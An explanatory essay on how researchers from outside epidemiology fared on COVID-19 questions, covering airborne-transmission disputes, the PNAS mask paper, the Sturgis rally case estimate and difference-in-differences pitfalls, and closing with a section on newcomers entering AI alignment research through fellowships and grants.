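I is the number of infectious people, q is the rate at which each one gives off infectious doses, p is the rate at which the others breathe, t is the time they spend together, and Q is the ventilation rate. An infection rate of 87% requires I × q × p × t ÷ Q to be about 2. Doubling the ventilation would halve that to 1 and reduce the share infected to about 64%. Quadrupling it would reduce the share to about 40%.

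The model is useful for deciding how much ventilation a room needs, but it is weak evidence that the virus was airborne. It assumes airborne spread, and a researcher can make it match almost any infection rate by choosing a suitable value of q.

In *Mechanistic transmission modeling of COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess cruise ship*, Azimi, Keshavarz and colleagues (2021) compared the routes of transmission within a single model and estimated that inhaled aerosols caused more than half of the infections on board. This includes aerosols inhaled at close range, so it doesn't mean that most of the infections spread from across a room. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how much virus each route delivers.

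An outbreak in a New Zealand isolation facility is harder to explain without airborne spread. *Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Delta Variant within Tightly Monitored Isolation Facility* (Fox-Lewis, Williamson and colleagues, 2022) describes a solo traveler and a group of five who stayed in rooms more than two meters apart across a corridor. The solo traveler and one member of the group tested positive first, and three more of the group tested positive later. The genetic sequences of those three people's viruses matched the solo traveler's and differed from their infected companion's, and the facility was the only place they had shared with the solo traveler.

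A single case like this shows that the virus can cross a corridor, though not how often it does. Evidence about typical infections is less direct. Wang and colleagues argue that people caught the virus much more easily indoors than outdoors, although large droplets fall the same way in both places. People also stand closer together and stay longer indoors, which may explain part of the difference. Poor ventilation is a more specific clue, because it lets aerosols build up but makes no difference to large droplets or dirty surfaces. People without symptoms, who were not coughing or sneezing, also spread the disease. *A Sanitation Argument for Clean Indoor Air* puts their share of infections at 33 to 59%.

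Each piece of evidence has an alternative explanation, but these differ from case to case, while airborne spread fits all the evidence. WHO acknowledged inhalation as a main route of transmission at both short and long range in April 2021, nine months after the open letter, and the CDC did so in May.

### Where the 5-micrometer line came from

Randall and colleagues tried to find out how a 5-micrometer boundary so clearly at odds with the physics had entered official guidelines. The guidelines often cited no source for it, and the sources they did cite tended to lead back to William Wells, who studied airborne infection with Mildred Wells in the 1930s. But in his 1934 papers, he didn't mention 5 micrometers and put the boundary at about 100 micrometers, where a droplet takes as long to fall as to evaporate.

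The smaller number seems to have come from lung research. Studies of industrial dust in the 1930s and 1940s suggested that only particles of up to about 5 micrometers reached the deepest parts of the lungs. That size became important in work on tuberculosis, and Randall and colleagues think later writers confused it with the size of particles that stay in the air. The 5-micrometer limit matters little for COVID-19, because the virus can also infect the nose and throat.

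Their explanation is partly inference. They found no document in which anyone openly made the mistake, and they say only that the focus on lungs "likely" made the number popular. Two of them, Linsey Marr and Jose-Luis Jimenez, are aerosol researchers who also co-wrote the review by Wang and colleagues, so they were not neutral. But anyone can check that the number is missing from Wells's early papers, and they found no other explanation that fits as well.

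The rule to stay one or two meters apart had an equally doubtful basis. In the 1890s, researchers in Carl Flügge's laboratory in Breslau put dishes around a room to catch what people coughed out, and waited up to five hours for it to settle. Bacteria reached dishes as far as nine meters from people who sneezed. In a later experiment, a speaker gargled with bacteria and recited Shakespeare to an empty House of Commons, and colonies grew more than 21 meters away. Health officials later remembered Flügge mainly for droplets that fell nearby. When researchers began photographing sneezes in the 1940s, their pictures covered only a meter or two, which helped keep attention on that distance.

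Specialists also had a historical reason to distrust claims of airborne spread. Before scientists accepted that microbes cause disease, many doctors blamed it on "miasma", or bad air. Charles Chapin, an influential American health officer, argued in 1910 that people mostly caught infections by contact, and feared that talk of airborne germs would distract people from hygiene. According to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, researchers then treated airborne spread as negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease until 1962, when an experiment showed that tuberculosis was airborne.

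Infection-control specialists who declared that COVID-19 was not airborne were themselves trespassing in Ballantyne's sense, because how a particle moves through a room is a question in physics. Randall and colleagues note that WHO's infection-control committee included several experts on handwashing but none on airborne transmission. It is therefore too simple to describe this history as outsiders correcting specialists.

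Some of the critics had already worked on infectious disease. Milton had measured influenza virus in patients' breath before the pandemic, and another signatory, Julian Tang, is a clinical virologist who had studied airborne infection for years. Both would probably count as specialists under Sikdar and colleagues' one-paper test. They were outsiders mainly to the committees that wrote the guidelines. Morawska, a physicist, better fits the usual idea of an outsider, but her research on indoor air was also closely related to the question of airborne spread.

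### The revised terms of 2024

WHO began a consultation in November 2021 to agree on the vocabulary. Yuguo Li, a mechanical engineer, chaired it with the microbiologist Gagandeep Kang, and the members included Morawska, Milton and Marr. One draft attracted 523 comments.

WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) abandons the 5-micrometer line between "droplets" and "aerosols" and replaces both terms with "infectious respiratory particles", which come in a continuous range of sizes. It uses "airborne transmission" for infection by particles that someone breathes in, at any distance. Infection by particles that land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes is "direct deposition", which happens only at short range. Both are forms of transmission "through the air".

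The critics won on the main point, since infection by inhalation now counts as airborne even when two people are face to face. But the group agreed only on terminology. Its members had held "mutually exclusive and diametrically opposed positions" on parts of the science, and some still did at the end. Much of the remaining disagreement is about protection in hospitals. If floating particles are dangerous at every distance, hospitals might need, as a precaution, to provide respirators, and sometimes special rooms, for everyone at risk. That would be expensive, especially for poor countries, so WHO wanted more research before changing its advice on infection control.

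Researchers still don't know exactly what share of close-range infections comes from inhalation and what share from direct deposition, or how the dose needed to infect someone depends on where in the body the particles land. Wang and colleagues, who were confident that airborne spread was the main route, also wanted research on how much ventilation different places need.

### Masks and a straight line

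A few weeks before the open letter, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) had defended airborne spread in a very different way in *Identifying airborne transmission as the dominant route for the spread of COVID-19*. The paper appeared on 11 June in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), a leading American journal. Its five authors included Renyi Zhang, an atmospheric chemist at Texas A&M University, and Mario Molina, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for showing how certain industrial gases destroy the ozone layer.

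Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the running total of confirmed cases in Italy and in New York City over the 26 days before each place introduced a mask rule. They extended each line to 9 May. The actual total that day was more than 78,000 cases below the line in Italy and more than 66,000 below it in New York, and they concluded that masks had prevented that many infections.

The faulty step was extending the line. A running total of cases rises in a straight line only while the number of new cases per day stays constant, which is roughly true around the peak of a wave. Once daily cases decline, the total falls below the extended line whether or not anyone wears a mask. In the following invented outbreak, nobody wears one.

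| Week | New cases | Running total | Line fitted to weeks 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 830 |
| 2 | 950 | 1,750 | 1,765 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,750 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 950 | 3,700 | 3,635 |
| 5 | 800 | 4,500 | 4,570 |
| 6 | 600 | 5,100 | 5,505 |
| 7 | 400 | 5,500 | 6,440 |

If the government had introduced a mask rule at the end of week 5, anyone using this method would conclude that the rule had prevented 940 cases by week 7, even if everyone had ignored it. The line's close fit to the first five weeks does not prevent this error. Statisticians measure fit by R², which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, and here it is 0.999. Zhang and colleagues reported the same value for American cases in April and early May, and thought such excellent fits made their projections reasonable. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, objected in Science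 Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at mandatory face masks* that outbreaks never follow a straight line for very long.

Lockdowns could also have reduced cases. Italy had imposed a national lockdown on 9 March and New York a stay-at-home order on 22 March, both weeks before the mask rules. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19*, which fitted an epidemic model to New York's first wave, estimated that reduced contact between people cut transmission by about 70% and that face coverings cut it by about another 7%. Those figures also depend on the model's assumptions, but the model accounted for both measures.

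Zhang and colleagues also used the wrong dates to measure the effect of mask rules. People who catch the virus typically enter the case count one or two weeks later, so a rule that began on 17 April could hardly have affected the count before the end of the month, but they counted prevented infections from the first day. For Italy, they used 6 April, when only northern regions such as Lombardy required masks, but compared national totals. The nationwide rule began on 4 May, five days before their data ended.

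The inference from masks to airborne spread was also weak. Zhang and colleagues assumed that distancing and quarantine were in force worldwide and had blocked spread by droplets and contact, which left the air as "the only viable route". But many places had no lockdown, and many people under lockdown still met others. Masks also stop droplets, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so even a perfect estimate of their benefit would not have shown which route mattered most.

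### The request for retraction

More than 40 scientists, many of them epidemiologists, asked PNAS on 18 June to retract the paper. They agreed that masks helped, but in a letter reported by BuzzFeed News they objected to "easily falsifiable claims" and flaws in the study's design. One such claim was that New York City's rules differed from the rest of the country's only on masks after 3 April. The signatories feared that people would gather in crowds, believing that a mask was enough. One of them explained the decision to sign in Retraction Watch's *I agree with your conclusions completely and your paper is still terrible* (2020).

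Some critics of the paper opposed retraction. David Kriebel, an epidemiologist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, said in CIDRAP's *Controversy on COVID-19 mask study spotlights messiness of science during a pandemic* that the study was flawed but that the problem was expecting certainty from science during an emergency. He would have preferred officials to recommend masks as their best judgment and admit that they might be wrong.

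Molina and Zhang replied in writing that the letter quoted them out of context and that the R² values on their graphs already expressed the statistical uncertainty, according to The UCSD Guardian's *UCSD Collaborated Research Paper on COVID-19 Called for Retraction* (2020). Molina told BuzzFeed News that the data were "surprisingly linear until something happens". As the invented outbreak shows, R² measures how well a line fits past data and doesn't show whether the trend is about to change.

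The journal's procedures had made the mistake easier to publish. Members of the National Academy of Sciences, including Molina, could submit up to two papers a year to PNAS and choose the reviewers themselves. Members were supposed to submit papers within their expertise, but no author or reviewer of this paper was an expert in infectious disease epidemiology. Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch told the New York Times that this kind of review was "only a few degrees removed from faked peer review" (Mandavilli, 2020, *Another one bites the dust*).

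May Berenbaum, the journal's editor-in-chief, said its leaders were discussing the paper and she was waiting to learn whether it had met the rules. In October PNAS published a critical letter by Ng, De Deyn and Yeo, *Do face masks help? is not the question* (2020), which objected to the straight lines and the neglected delay. *Reply to Zhang et al* (2020) had already offered a counterexample and argued that the method attributed the effects of physical distancing to masks. The journal did not retract the paper.

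### Aerosol physics and epidemic curves

The paper's claim about airborne spread has held up much better than its method. Molina told BuzzFeed News that the danger of tiny floating particles was "obvious to people who deal with air quality", and he was closer to the truth on this than WHO was at the time. But the case counts in his paper did not establish that danger, so the 78,000 infections supposedly prevented in Italy were not a good reason to accept the claim.

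Morawska and Molina had both spent much of their careers studying particles or gases in the air, and both argued for airborne spread in the summer of 2020. Morawska's open letter was much sounder than Molina's PNAS paper. Its reliance on what aerosol scientists already knew explains the difference better than a general lack of expertise, haste or the state of the data. Stokes' law applies to a particle from someone's lungs just as it does to one from a chimney, so Ballantyne would expect this knowledge to carry over. The PNAS paper depended on predicting an epidemic and separating the effects of overlapping policies, which is difficult even for economists who specialize in measuring policy effects.

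The comparison is imperfect because the letter was an appeal based on other people's research, which is easier to get right than a new analysis, and its signatories included doctors and virologists who could correct the physicists. Molina's team had no such help and chose its own reviewers. An epidemiologist on the team would probably have objected to the straight line immediately. On 12 June, the day after the paper came out, the Johns Hopkins epidemiologist Kate Grabowski announced that four scientists from an expert group there had reviewed it and thought PNAS should retract it.

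## Economists who estimated the effects of policies and gatherings

The atmospheric chemists who extended a straight line in PNAS were trying to estimate how many people would have caught the virus without a mask rule. Economists had long experience with such questions. They can rarely assign laws at random, so they study the effects of a smoking ban, for example, by comparing places that have one with places that don't. In 2020 they used the same methods to study lockdowns, mask rules and crowds. These methods are much better than drawing a line through one country's case counts, but economists had developed them mostly for outcomes that don't spread from person to person.

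### Difference-in-differences

One of the standard methods is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a place that introduced a policy with the change over the same period in a place that did not:

estimated effect = (after − before, with the policy) − (after − before, without it)

Subtracting the earlier figures removes lasting differences between the places. Subtracting the second place's change removes anything that affected both equally, such as a national holiday. The remainder is the effect of the policy, provided that the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Economists call this condition the common trends assumption.

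Epidemics often break it. Each infected person infects others, so a place with many cases will usually gain more new ones than a place with few. Suppose county A introduces a policy that has no effect, and county B does nothing.

| County | Cases before | Cases after | Increase | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, with the policy | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| B, without it | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100% |

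A researcher who applies the method to raw counts will conclude that A's policy caused 1,000 − 100 = 900 extra cases, whereas applying it to growth rates correctly shows no effect. Raw counts can even make an effective policy look harmful. If the policy had halved A's growth, A would have ended with 1,500 cases instead of 2,000, but the researcher would still conclude that the policy caused 500 − 100 = 400 extra cases.

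Economists usually deal with this by taking logarithms, since doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm of any number. This works only if cases in both places would have grown at the same rate without the policy. Suppose A's wave was already ending, and its cases would have risen from 1,000 to 1,200 whatever the government did. Because B's cases doubled, economists using this method would predict 2,000 cases for A and conclude that a useless policy had prevented 800. This mistake is easy to make because governments tend to act when an outbreak is bad, which is often shortly before it peaks.

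### Madrid and Liverpool

Economists soon warned one another about these problems. In *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies*, Goodman-Bacon and Marcus (2020) imagined a study of whether Madrid's lockdown reduced cases, with Liverpool as the comparison. Spain locked down on 14 March 2020 and Britain on 24 March, so for about ten days only Madrid was under lockdown.

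The comparison fails in several ways. Spain closed Madrid's schools on 13 March and banned public events on the 14th, either of which might have reduced cases. Madrid's outbreak was also worse and peaked earlier, and its cases might have fallen anyway. In both cities people had begun avoiding public transport days before their lockdowns. About 3,000 football fans traveled from Spain to Liverpool for a match on 11 March, so Spain's outbreak may have affected Liverpool's. Infections also take time to enter the case count, so the lockdown could hardly have changed the figures for much of the period.

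These problems bias estimates of a lockdown's effect in different directions. People's own precautions inflate the estimate, because the researcher credits the lockdown with changes people had already begun to make. Travel between the cities lowers it, because a lockdown that protects Madrid also protects Liverpool. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus advise researchers who can't remove a bias to at least state its direction.

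If the days after 24 March are included, a standard analysis would use Madrid, which was already locked down, as the comparison for Liverpool's lockdown. If the effect of Madrid's lockdown was still growing, it would improve the trend in Madrid's cases and make Liverpool's lockdown look less effective than it was. Newer versions of the method avoid this problem, for instance by comparing each place only with places that have not yet adopted the policy.

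Goodman-Bacon and Marcus also recommend estimating the effect separately for each day before and after a policy begins. If cases appear to respond the next day, something other than the policy must be responsible. This check would have revealed one of the errors in the PNAS mask paper, which counted prevented infections from the first day of the policy.

### The Sturgis motorcycle rally

In August 2020 about 460,000 people attended a ten-day motorcycle rally in Sturgis, South Dakota, a city of about 7,000. Few wore masks, and the bars stayed open. By 8 September, newspapers were reporting an estimate that the rally had led to more than 250,000 cases of COVID-19. The estimate came from *The Contagion Externality of a Superspreading Event*, a working paper by four economists (Dave, Friedson and colleagues, 2020) that used data up to 2 September.

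They used location data from 45 million anonymous phones and identified each visitor's home county by where the phone usually was at night. About 91% of the visiting phones were from outside South Dakota.

The team compared Meade County, which includes Sturgis, with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other counties chosen to match Meade's case numbers before the rally. By 2 September, Meade had 6 to 7 more cases per 1,000 people than this average, or about 177 to 195 extra cases.

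Dave and colleagues used difference-in-differences to produce the national estimate. They grouped counties outside South Dakota by the share of their phones that had appeared at the rally, then compared each group with counties that had sent no detectable visitors.

| Visitors relative to the county's phones | Estimated rise in total cases |
| --- | --- |
| Highest group | 10.7% |
| Second highest | 12.5% |
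| Middle | about 7% |
| Two lowest | no clear rise |

The team used logarithms and so avoided the mistake in the example of counties A and B. They also allowed each county its own trend, and found that cases in the groups had followed similar paths before the rally.

Dave and colleagues estimated the number of extra cases by multiplying the percentage rise in each of the top three groups of counties by the cases those counties had already recorded before the rally, which gave 263,708. Another 3,000 or so in South Dakota brought the total to 266,796, or 19% of all new American cases in the month. At $46,000 a case, the cost was about $12.2 billion, which they noted would have been enough to pay everyone who attended $26,553.64 to stay away. In another version of the working paper, they changed "approximately" $12.2 billion to "as much as" $12.2 billion.

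The multiplication makes the total very sensitive to small errors in the percentages. If rises of 7% to 12.5% added 263,708 cases, the counties must have had between 2.1 and 3.8 million cases before the rally. An error of one percentage point would change the total by 21,000 to 38,000 cases, many times the estimated effect in South Dakota.

COVID-19 waves tended to hit whole regions at once, so a wave in the states that sent many riders could look like an effect of the rally. When Dave and colleagues adjusted for regional changes, their estimate fell by more than 150,000 cases to 115,283, a figure they gave in a footnote. They had a reason to prefer the larger estimate, since returning riders may have infected people in neighboring counties, and comparing neighbors would then hide part of the effect. But a regional wave is at least as plausible an explanation for the difference, and both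 analyses are defensible.

### The objections and the reply

Jennifer Beam Dowd, an epidemiologist at Oxford, published a critique in Slate within days. She objected that the comparison assumed common trends, which seldom hold for an infectious disease, and that the team had not asked whether so many infections were possible in the time available. *Did the Sturgis bike rally really cause 266,796 new COVID-19 cases?*, a summary on Those Nerdy Girls, a science communication site she contributes to, outlines the arithmetic. Under the very pessimistic assumption that 1% of the people at the rally arrived infectious and each infected ten others, there would have been about 46,000 infections. To reach 266,796, each of those infected people would have had to infect nearly five more, and all of the cases would have had to be tested and officially counted by 2 September, 17 days after the rally ended.

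This objection is stronger than the general complaint about assumptions because it doesn't depend on which counties the team compared. It also shows a limitation of the economists' method, difference-in-differences, which doesn't model who infected whom. Researchers can therefore use it when nobody has that information, but nothing in the calculation prevents an impossible answer. An epidemic modeler would probably have tried to reproduce the number by simulating the outbreak.

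Other critics were less persuasive. Derek Chapman, an epidemiologist at Virginia Commonwealth University, told PolitiFact that the team appeared to blame the rally for every case in the riders' home areas, but the team counted only the rise relative to other counties. Andrew Noymer, who studies population health at the University of California, Irvine, made a better point, that people willing to attend such a rally might have caught the virus somewhere else. The similar trends before August weaken this objection somewhat, but they don't rule out that less cautious places were about to have a wave anyway.

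Johns Hopkins' review of *The Contagion Externality of a Superspreading Event*, posted on 11 September, found the local increase convincing and the national estimate weak. The reviewers criticized the synthetic controls for drawing on very few regions, but estimates based on those controls made up only about 1% of the national total. They also said that the team had ignored changes in testing, but it had adjusted for each state's testing rate. That adjustment would still miss a local surge in testing, and Sturgis had promised its residents cheap tests after the rally. The reviewers were right that a national figure needed a range of uncertainty, which the working paper did not give.

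Some of the criticism came from other economists. Ashley O'Donoghue, an economist at a Boston hospital, also thought the figure was too high, and Aaron Yelowitz, an economist at the University of Kentucky, expected referees to demand other versions of the analysis, some with very different results.

Dave and colleagues stood by the study. Dave called 266,796 "a ballpark estimate" and told PolitiFact that the results implied 90% confidence that there were at least 100,000 cases. But that kind of confidence level usually accounts only for chance variation, and the main doubt was whether the comparison counties showed what would have happened without the rally. The team also argued that cases spread over hundreds of counties would not cause an obvious spike in any one of them. That is a fair reply to people who had looked for spikes, but it doesn't address Dowd's arithmetic.

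They could also point out that similar methods had found no significant rise in cases after the Black Lives Matter protests or Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa. Those findings make the Sturgis result harder to dismiss as a product of the researchers' expectations.

Contact tracing, in which officials ask patients whom they have met, found far fewer cases. By 10 September tracers had linked 328 cases to the rally across 21 states. *COVID-19 Outbreak Associated with a 10-Day Motorcycle Rally in a Neighboring State* (Firestone, Wienkes and colleagues, 2020) later reported 86 cases in Minnesota, 51 in people infected in connection with the event itself and 35 in their contacts. These numbers are certainly too low. *Looking under the lamp-post*, a study of how well American contact tracing worked, notes that only 41 of the 86 reported any close contacts. The true national total lies between the few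 hundred cases that tracers found and the economists' estimate, but nobody has good evidence for where in that range it falls.

The Southern Economic Journal published the study in 2021 as Dave, McNichols and Sabia's *The contagion externality of a superspreading event*. Friedson was no longer an author. The percentages seem to have held up better than the total, and a modest percentage rise in the counties that sent the most people is much easier to believe than a precise national case count. *Looking under the lamp-post* puts that rise at 6.4% to 12.5%, close to the working paper's 7% to 12.5%.

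The working paper's main fault resembles that of the Santa Clara survey. Both teams had reason to think they had found something real, but their data could not support their claims about its size. Haste probably contributed to the error in the Sturgis paper, since its estimate was in the news six days after the data ended. But the team had already calculated the lower figure, so it did not need more time to see how uncertain the higher one was.

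### The review by Haber and colleagues

In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2021) searched PubMed for peer-reviewed articles, published by 26 November 2020, whose main purpose was to measure the effect of a government policy on COVID-19 itself. They found 36, of which 23 were about stay-at-home orders.

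The reviewers immediately rejected nine papers. Eight only compared figures from before and after a policy, and one compared places at a single point in time. Neither design can separate the effect of a policy from the natural course of an epidemic. Three reviewers then assessed each of the other 27 papers and agreed on answers to four questions.

| Design question | Papers that passed, out of 27 |
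| --- | --- |
| Does a graph show the outcome over time? | 20 |
| Is the assumed shape of the trend suitable for an epidemic, and do the authors justify it? | 5 |
| Does the analysis allow for the delay before a policy takes effect? | 19 |
| Have the authors dealt with everything else that changed at the same time? | 3 |

Only one paper passed on all four questions. The reviewers also gave an overall judgment, in which they could forgive a minor failing, and accepted four of the original 36 papers. Passing was a low bar, because the reviewers did not check the data or the details of the statistics. In the version that BMJ Open published in 2022, Haber and colleagues describe the questions as necessary but not sufficient for a strong design.

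The exact number of papers that passed is less certain than it looks, because the reviewers often disagreed at first. Their overall ratings scored 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of their individual ratings, 45% were passes, but after discussion they passed only four of the 27 papers (15%). Haber and colleagues think the discussions brought out problems that one person had missed. That is likely, but a group may also settle too readily on its harshest member's view, and in 21 of the 27 cases the final rating matched the lowest individual one.

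Avoiding the two most common mistakes takes different kinds of knowledge. Many of the papers assumed that case counts would follow a straight line, as the PNAS mask paper did, and an epidemiologist should notice that quickly. Nearly all failed to separate the policy's effect from the effects of other policies introduced at about the same time, a problem economists learn to look for. Neither mistake was obscure by then. Haber and colleagues point out that guidance on using difference-in-differences for COVID-19 policies had been available since May 2020.

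However, the review can't show that economists did worse than others, because Haber and colleagues did not compare the papers by their authors' disciplines. Since only four papers passed, such a comparison would have shown very little. The sample probably contains few papers by economists, because PubMed mainly covers medicine and the review excluded preprints, while economists often release their work as working papers. The Sturgis study would not have qualified, since it had not passed peer review and was about a gathering, not a government policy. Haber and colleagues expected that many preprints would do well by their standards.

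Haber and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the circumstances. Governments introduced many measures within days of one another while people were changing their behavior anyway, so even an excellent team might not have been able to isolate the effect of one policy. Some of the papers that failed were close to the best anyone could have done. They stressed that weak studies are not evidence that the policies didn't work. They thought researchers would have more success measuring a whole package of restrictions together, or the effects of lifting them, when fewer things were changing.

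### What economists and epidemiologists could learn from each other

Some epidemiologists were unhappy with economists for reasons other than the quality of their estimates. In *Epidemiology's Time of Need*, published in an economics journal, Boston University epidemiologist Eleanor Murray (2020) wrote that many economists wanted to help control the pandemic, but that others "seem more interested in attacking epidemiology than attacking the virus". She explained how epidemiology works and where it doesn't, and asked economists to join epidemiologists in developing an economics of epidemics.

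In the American Economic Association's *How economists can help combat COVID-19* (2020), she said that many questions about the pandemic's effects were beyond her own field's expertise, so her appeal was not a demand that economists stay out. The benefits of a lockdown, for example, have to be weighed against its cost, and Goodman-Bacon and Marcus cite an estimate that business closures in Europe reduced economic output by 3% a month. An epidemiologist has no special training in judging such an estimate. But economists who study those costs also need epidemiology. Jobs and spending depend partly on how many people nearby are ill, so a comparison of two counties' job losses can be wrong for the same reason as a comparison of their cases.

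Economists' close attention to how people respond to risk was one of their more useful contributions. A model that assumes people carry on as usual until the government stops them will overestimate the effect of a lockdown. In Madrid and Liverpool, for example, people cut their use of public transport before the government restricted them. Epidemiologists need measurements of such changes to include them in their models.

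Phone data could provide some of these. In their earlier studies of the protests and the Tulsa rally, Dave and colleagues had found that other residents stayed at home more while the crowds were out, which may be why cases did not noticeably rise. During the motorcycle rally in Meade County, by contrast, residents spent about an hour less at home each day than the comparison predicted, probably because many of them joined in. A modeler who counted only the people in the crowd would therefore miss that two crowds of the same size can have very different effects, depending on what everyone else does.

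Haber's group is an example of the cooperation Murray wanted. Its members came from schools of public health, medicine and public policy, and its reviewers had experience in fields including epidemiology and econometrics, the branch of economics that develops methods such as difference-in-differences.

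## Outsiders entering AI alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The field is much younger than epidemiology was when economists and physicists entered it in 2020, so many alignment researchers trained in other disciplines. Alignment research is growing quickly, and governments and companies are paying outsiders to join. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of outsiders' alignment papers with specialists', so any judgment of the newcomers has to rest on indirect evidence and on how closely their situation resembles that of the outsiders who wrote about COVID-19.

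### The growth of the field

In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, and about 500 on policy and other nontechnical safety work. In 2022 the figures were about 300 and 100. These rough counts cover organizations that focus on safety and leave out many university researchers who study the same problems. Even so, the field is small, and nearly five times as many physicists and astronomers wrote about COVID-19.

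The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted nine AI safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of all the papers they accepted. In 2026, the first two of these conferences to meet accepted 999, or 8.3%. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, so it probably misclassified some borderline ones. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a known link to an organization or funder dedicated to AI safety, compared with only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text was available.

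Most safety papers now come from people outside the dedicated organizations, but it is unclear how many of them are outsiders to the field. The largest topic is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A professor who spent ten years studying networks that classify photographs and now studies language models has changed subject only slightly. Sikdar and colleagues would count this professor as an outsider because they require one earlier paper on the topic. Ioannidis and colleagues would not, because they require only that the work fall within a researcher's three usual subfields.

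### Training programs

Many newcomers enter through fellowships that pair them with an experienced researcher. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programs for people without the usual academic or company connections, and most require neither a PhD nor earlier papers in machine learning. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish technical safety fellowships in 2026, three or four times the number who worked full time on technical safety the year before, though not all of the fellows will stay in the field.

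MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* explains how this well-known fellowship chooses its participants. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. For its experimental research track, it scored applicants on research skills (50%), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%). It discounted research skills gained in other fields, multiplying the research skills score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was distant.

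If two applicants each score 80 out of 100 for research skills, the one with directly relevant experience gets 80 × 0.50 = 40 points toward the total, while the one from a distant field gets 80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 24. The second applicant would have to score about 46 points higher on technical skills to make up the difference. MATS evidently expects outsiders to be at a disadvantage, but its analysis does not test whether 0.60 is the right multiplier.

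The same analysis covers what fellows published afterwards. Of the 295 fellows who last took part in one of the eight cohorts before the most recent in the data, 203 (69%) had published at least one paper. In the most recent cohort, 12 of 87 had published, but they had had only about six months to do so. Information from the applications predicted moderately well who would publish, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78 in the four cohorts tested. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them. The lower ends of the uncertainty ranges were also below 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

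A paper count is a poor measure of quality, and MATS did not compare fellows by their previous fields. It has most of the data for such a comparison, since it now grades the relevance of applicants' experience and tracks their publications. But applicants from distant fields have to be better in other ways to get in, so a comparison of fellows alone could show no difference even if ordinary outsiders did much worse. The study of doctoral students by Xiang and colleagues had the same problem. Following applicants who just missed an offer would help, because many of them presumably tried to enter the field anyway.

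### Grants for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tried to attract established researchers from other subjects. Its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The project had £27 million, or about £450,000 for each of the 60.

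This resembles the special COVID-19 grants that worried Pai, but the institute selected applicants more carefully than an emergency call usually allows. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. It can also give grantees a specialist to consult throughout the project, which is close to what Ballantyne and Dunning recommended for outsiders in 2020.

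It is less clear whether the money will last long enough for outsiders to become specialists. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round for that summer. Applications later closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. It is too early to judge the quality of the first 60 projects.

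### Skills that carry over

Two of the funded projects show which parts of an outsider's knowledge might transfer. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behavior. They and their colleagues plan to apply this work to AI systems, including to what a system should remember and forget. Economists know a great deal about designing rules for people whose aims differ from the rule-maker's, but their models usually assume an agent with definite preferences. Whether a language model has anything similar is a question about machine learning, and a wrong answer could invalidate the economists' conclusions even if their mathematics is correct.

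The other project is by the Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers step by step until it performs well, and researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions the process will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed a training method that uses the physical idea of conserved energy, so that its results should follow a known probability distribution. That work is physics and mathematics, Silverstein's specialty. The researchers also have to find out whether more predictable training lets them steer a model toward safer behavior, which doesn't follow from the physics.

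The PNAS mask paper, written by atmospheric chemists, went wrong at a similar point, when it moved from floating particles to forecasting case counts. The Stanford group at least plans to test the uncertain step experimentally.

### Whether there is settled expertise to lack

One argument for welcoming outsiders is that alignment is too young to have real experts. If nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people, a physicist who starts today may be almost as close to the answer as someone who has worked on it for ten years. The field's usual rules might even hold researchers back, as the 5-micrometer rule did in the dispute over airborne spread.

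The pivot penalty appeared in COVID-19 research even though the virus was new, but specialists were applying knowledge much older than the virus. Epidemic modelers, for example, knew to expect the slow decline that IHME's early forecasts missed. The pandemic therefore shows that existing expertise can help with a new problem, but it provides little evidence about a field that has no existing expertise to apply.

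Alignment research involves some expertise, though much of it belongs to machine learning in general. An experienced researcher knows, for example, that two training runs with the same settings can give different results, and that a new method needs a fair comparison with existing ones. An economist may have to learn this, while someone from another branch of machine learning already knows it. There is less expertise specific to alignment. It includes knowing which promising ideas have already failed, and people who tried them may never have published the failures.

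Inexperience in the wider field does seem to matter, judging by figures from ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. About 20% of the papers submitted for 2026 had no author among the conference's reviewers. The organizers rejected a quarter of these papers without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Reviewers at ICLR don't see authors' names, so reputation should explain less of this gap than it might of a gap in citations.

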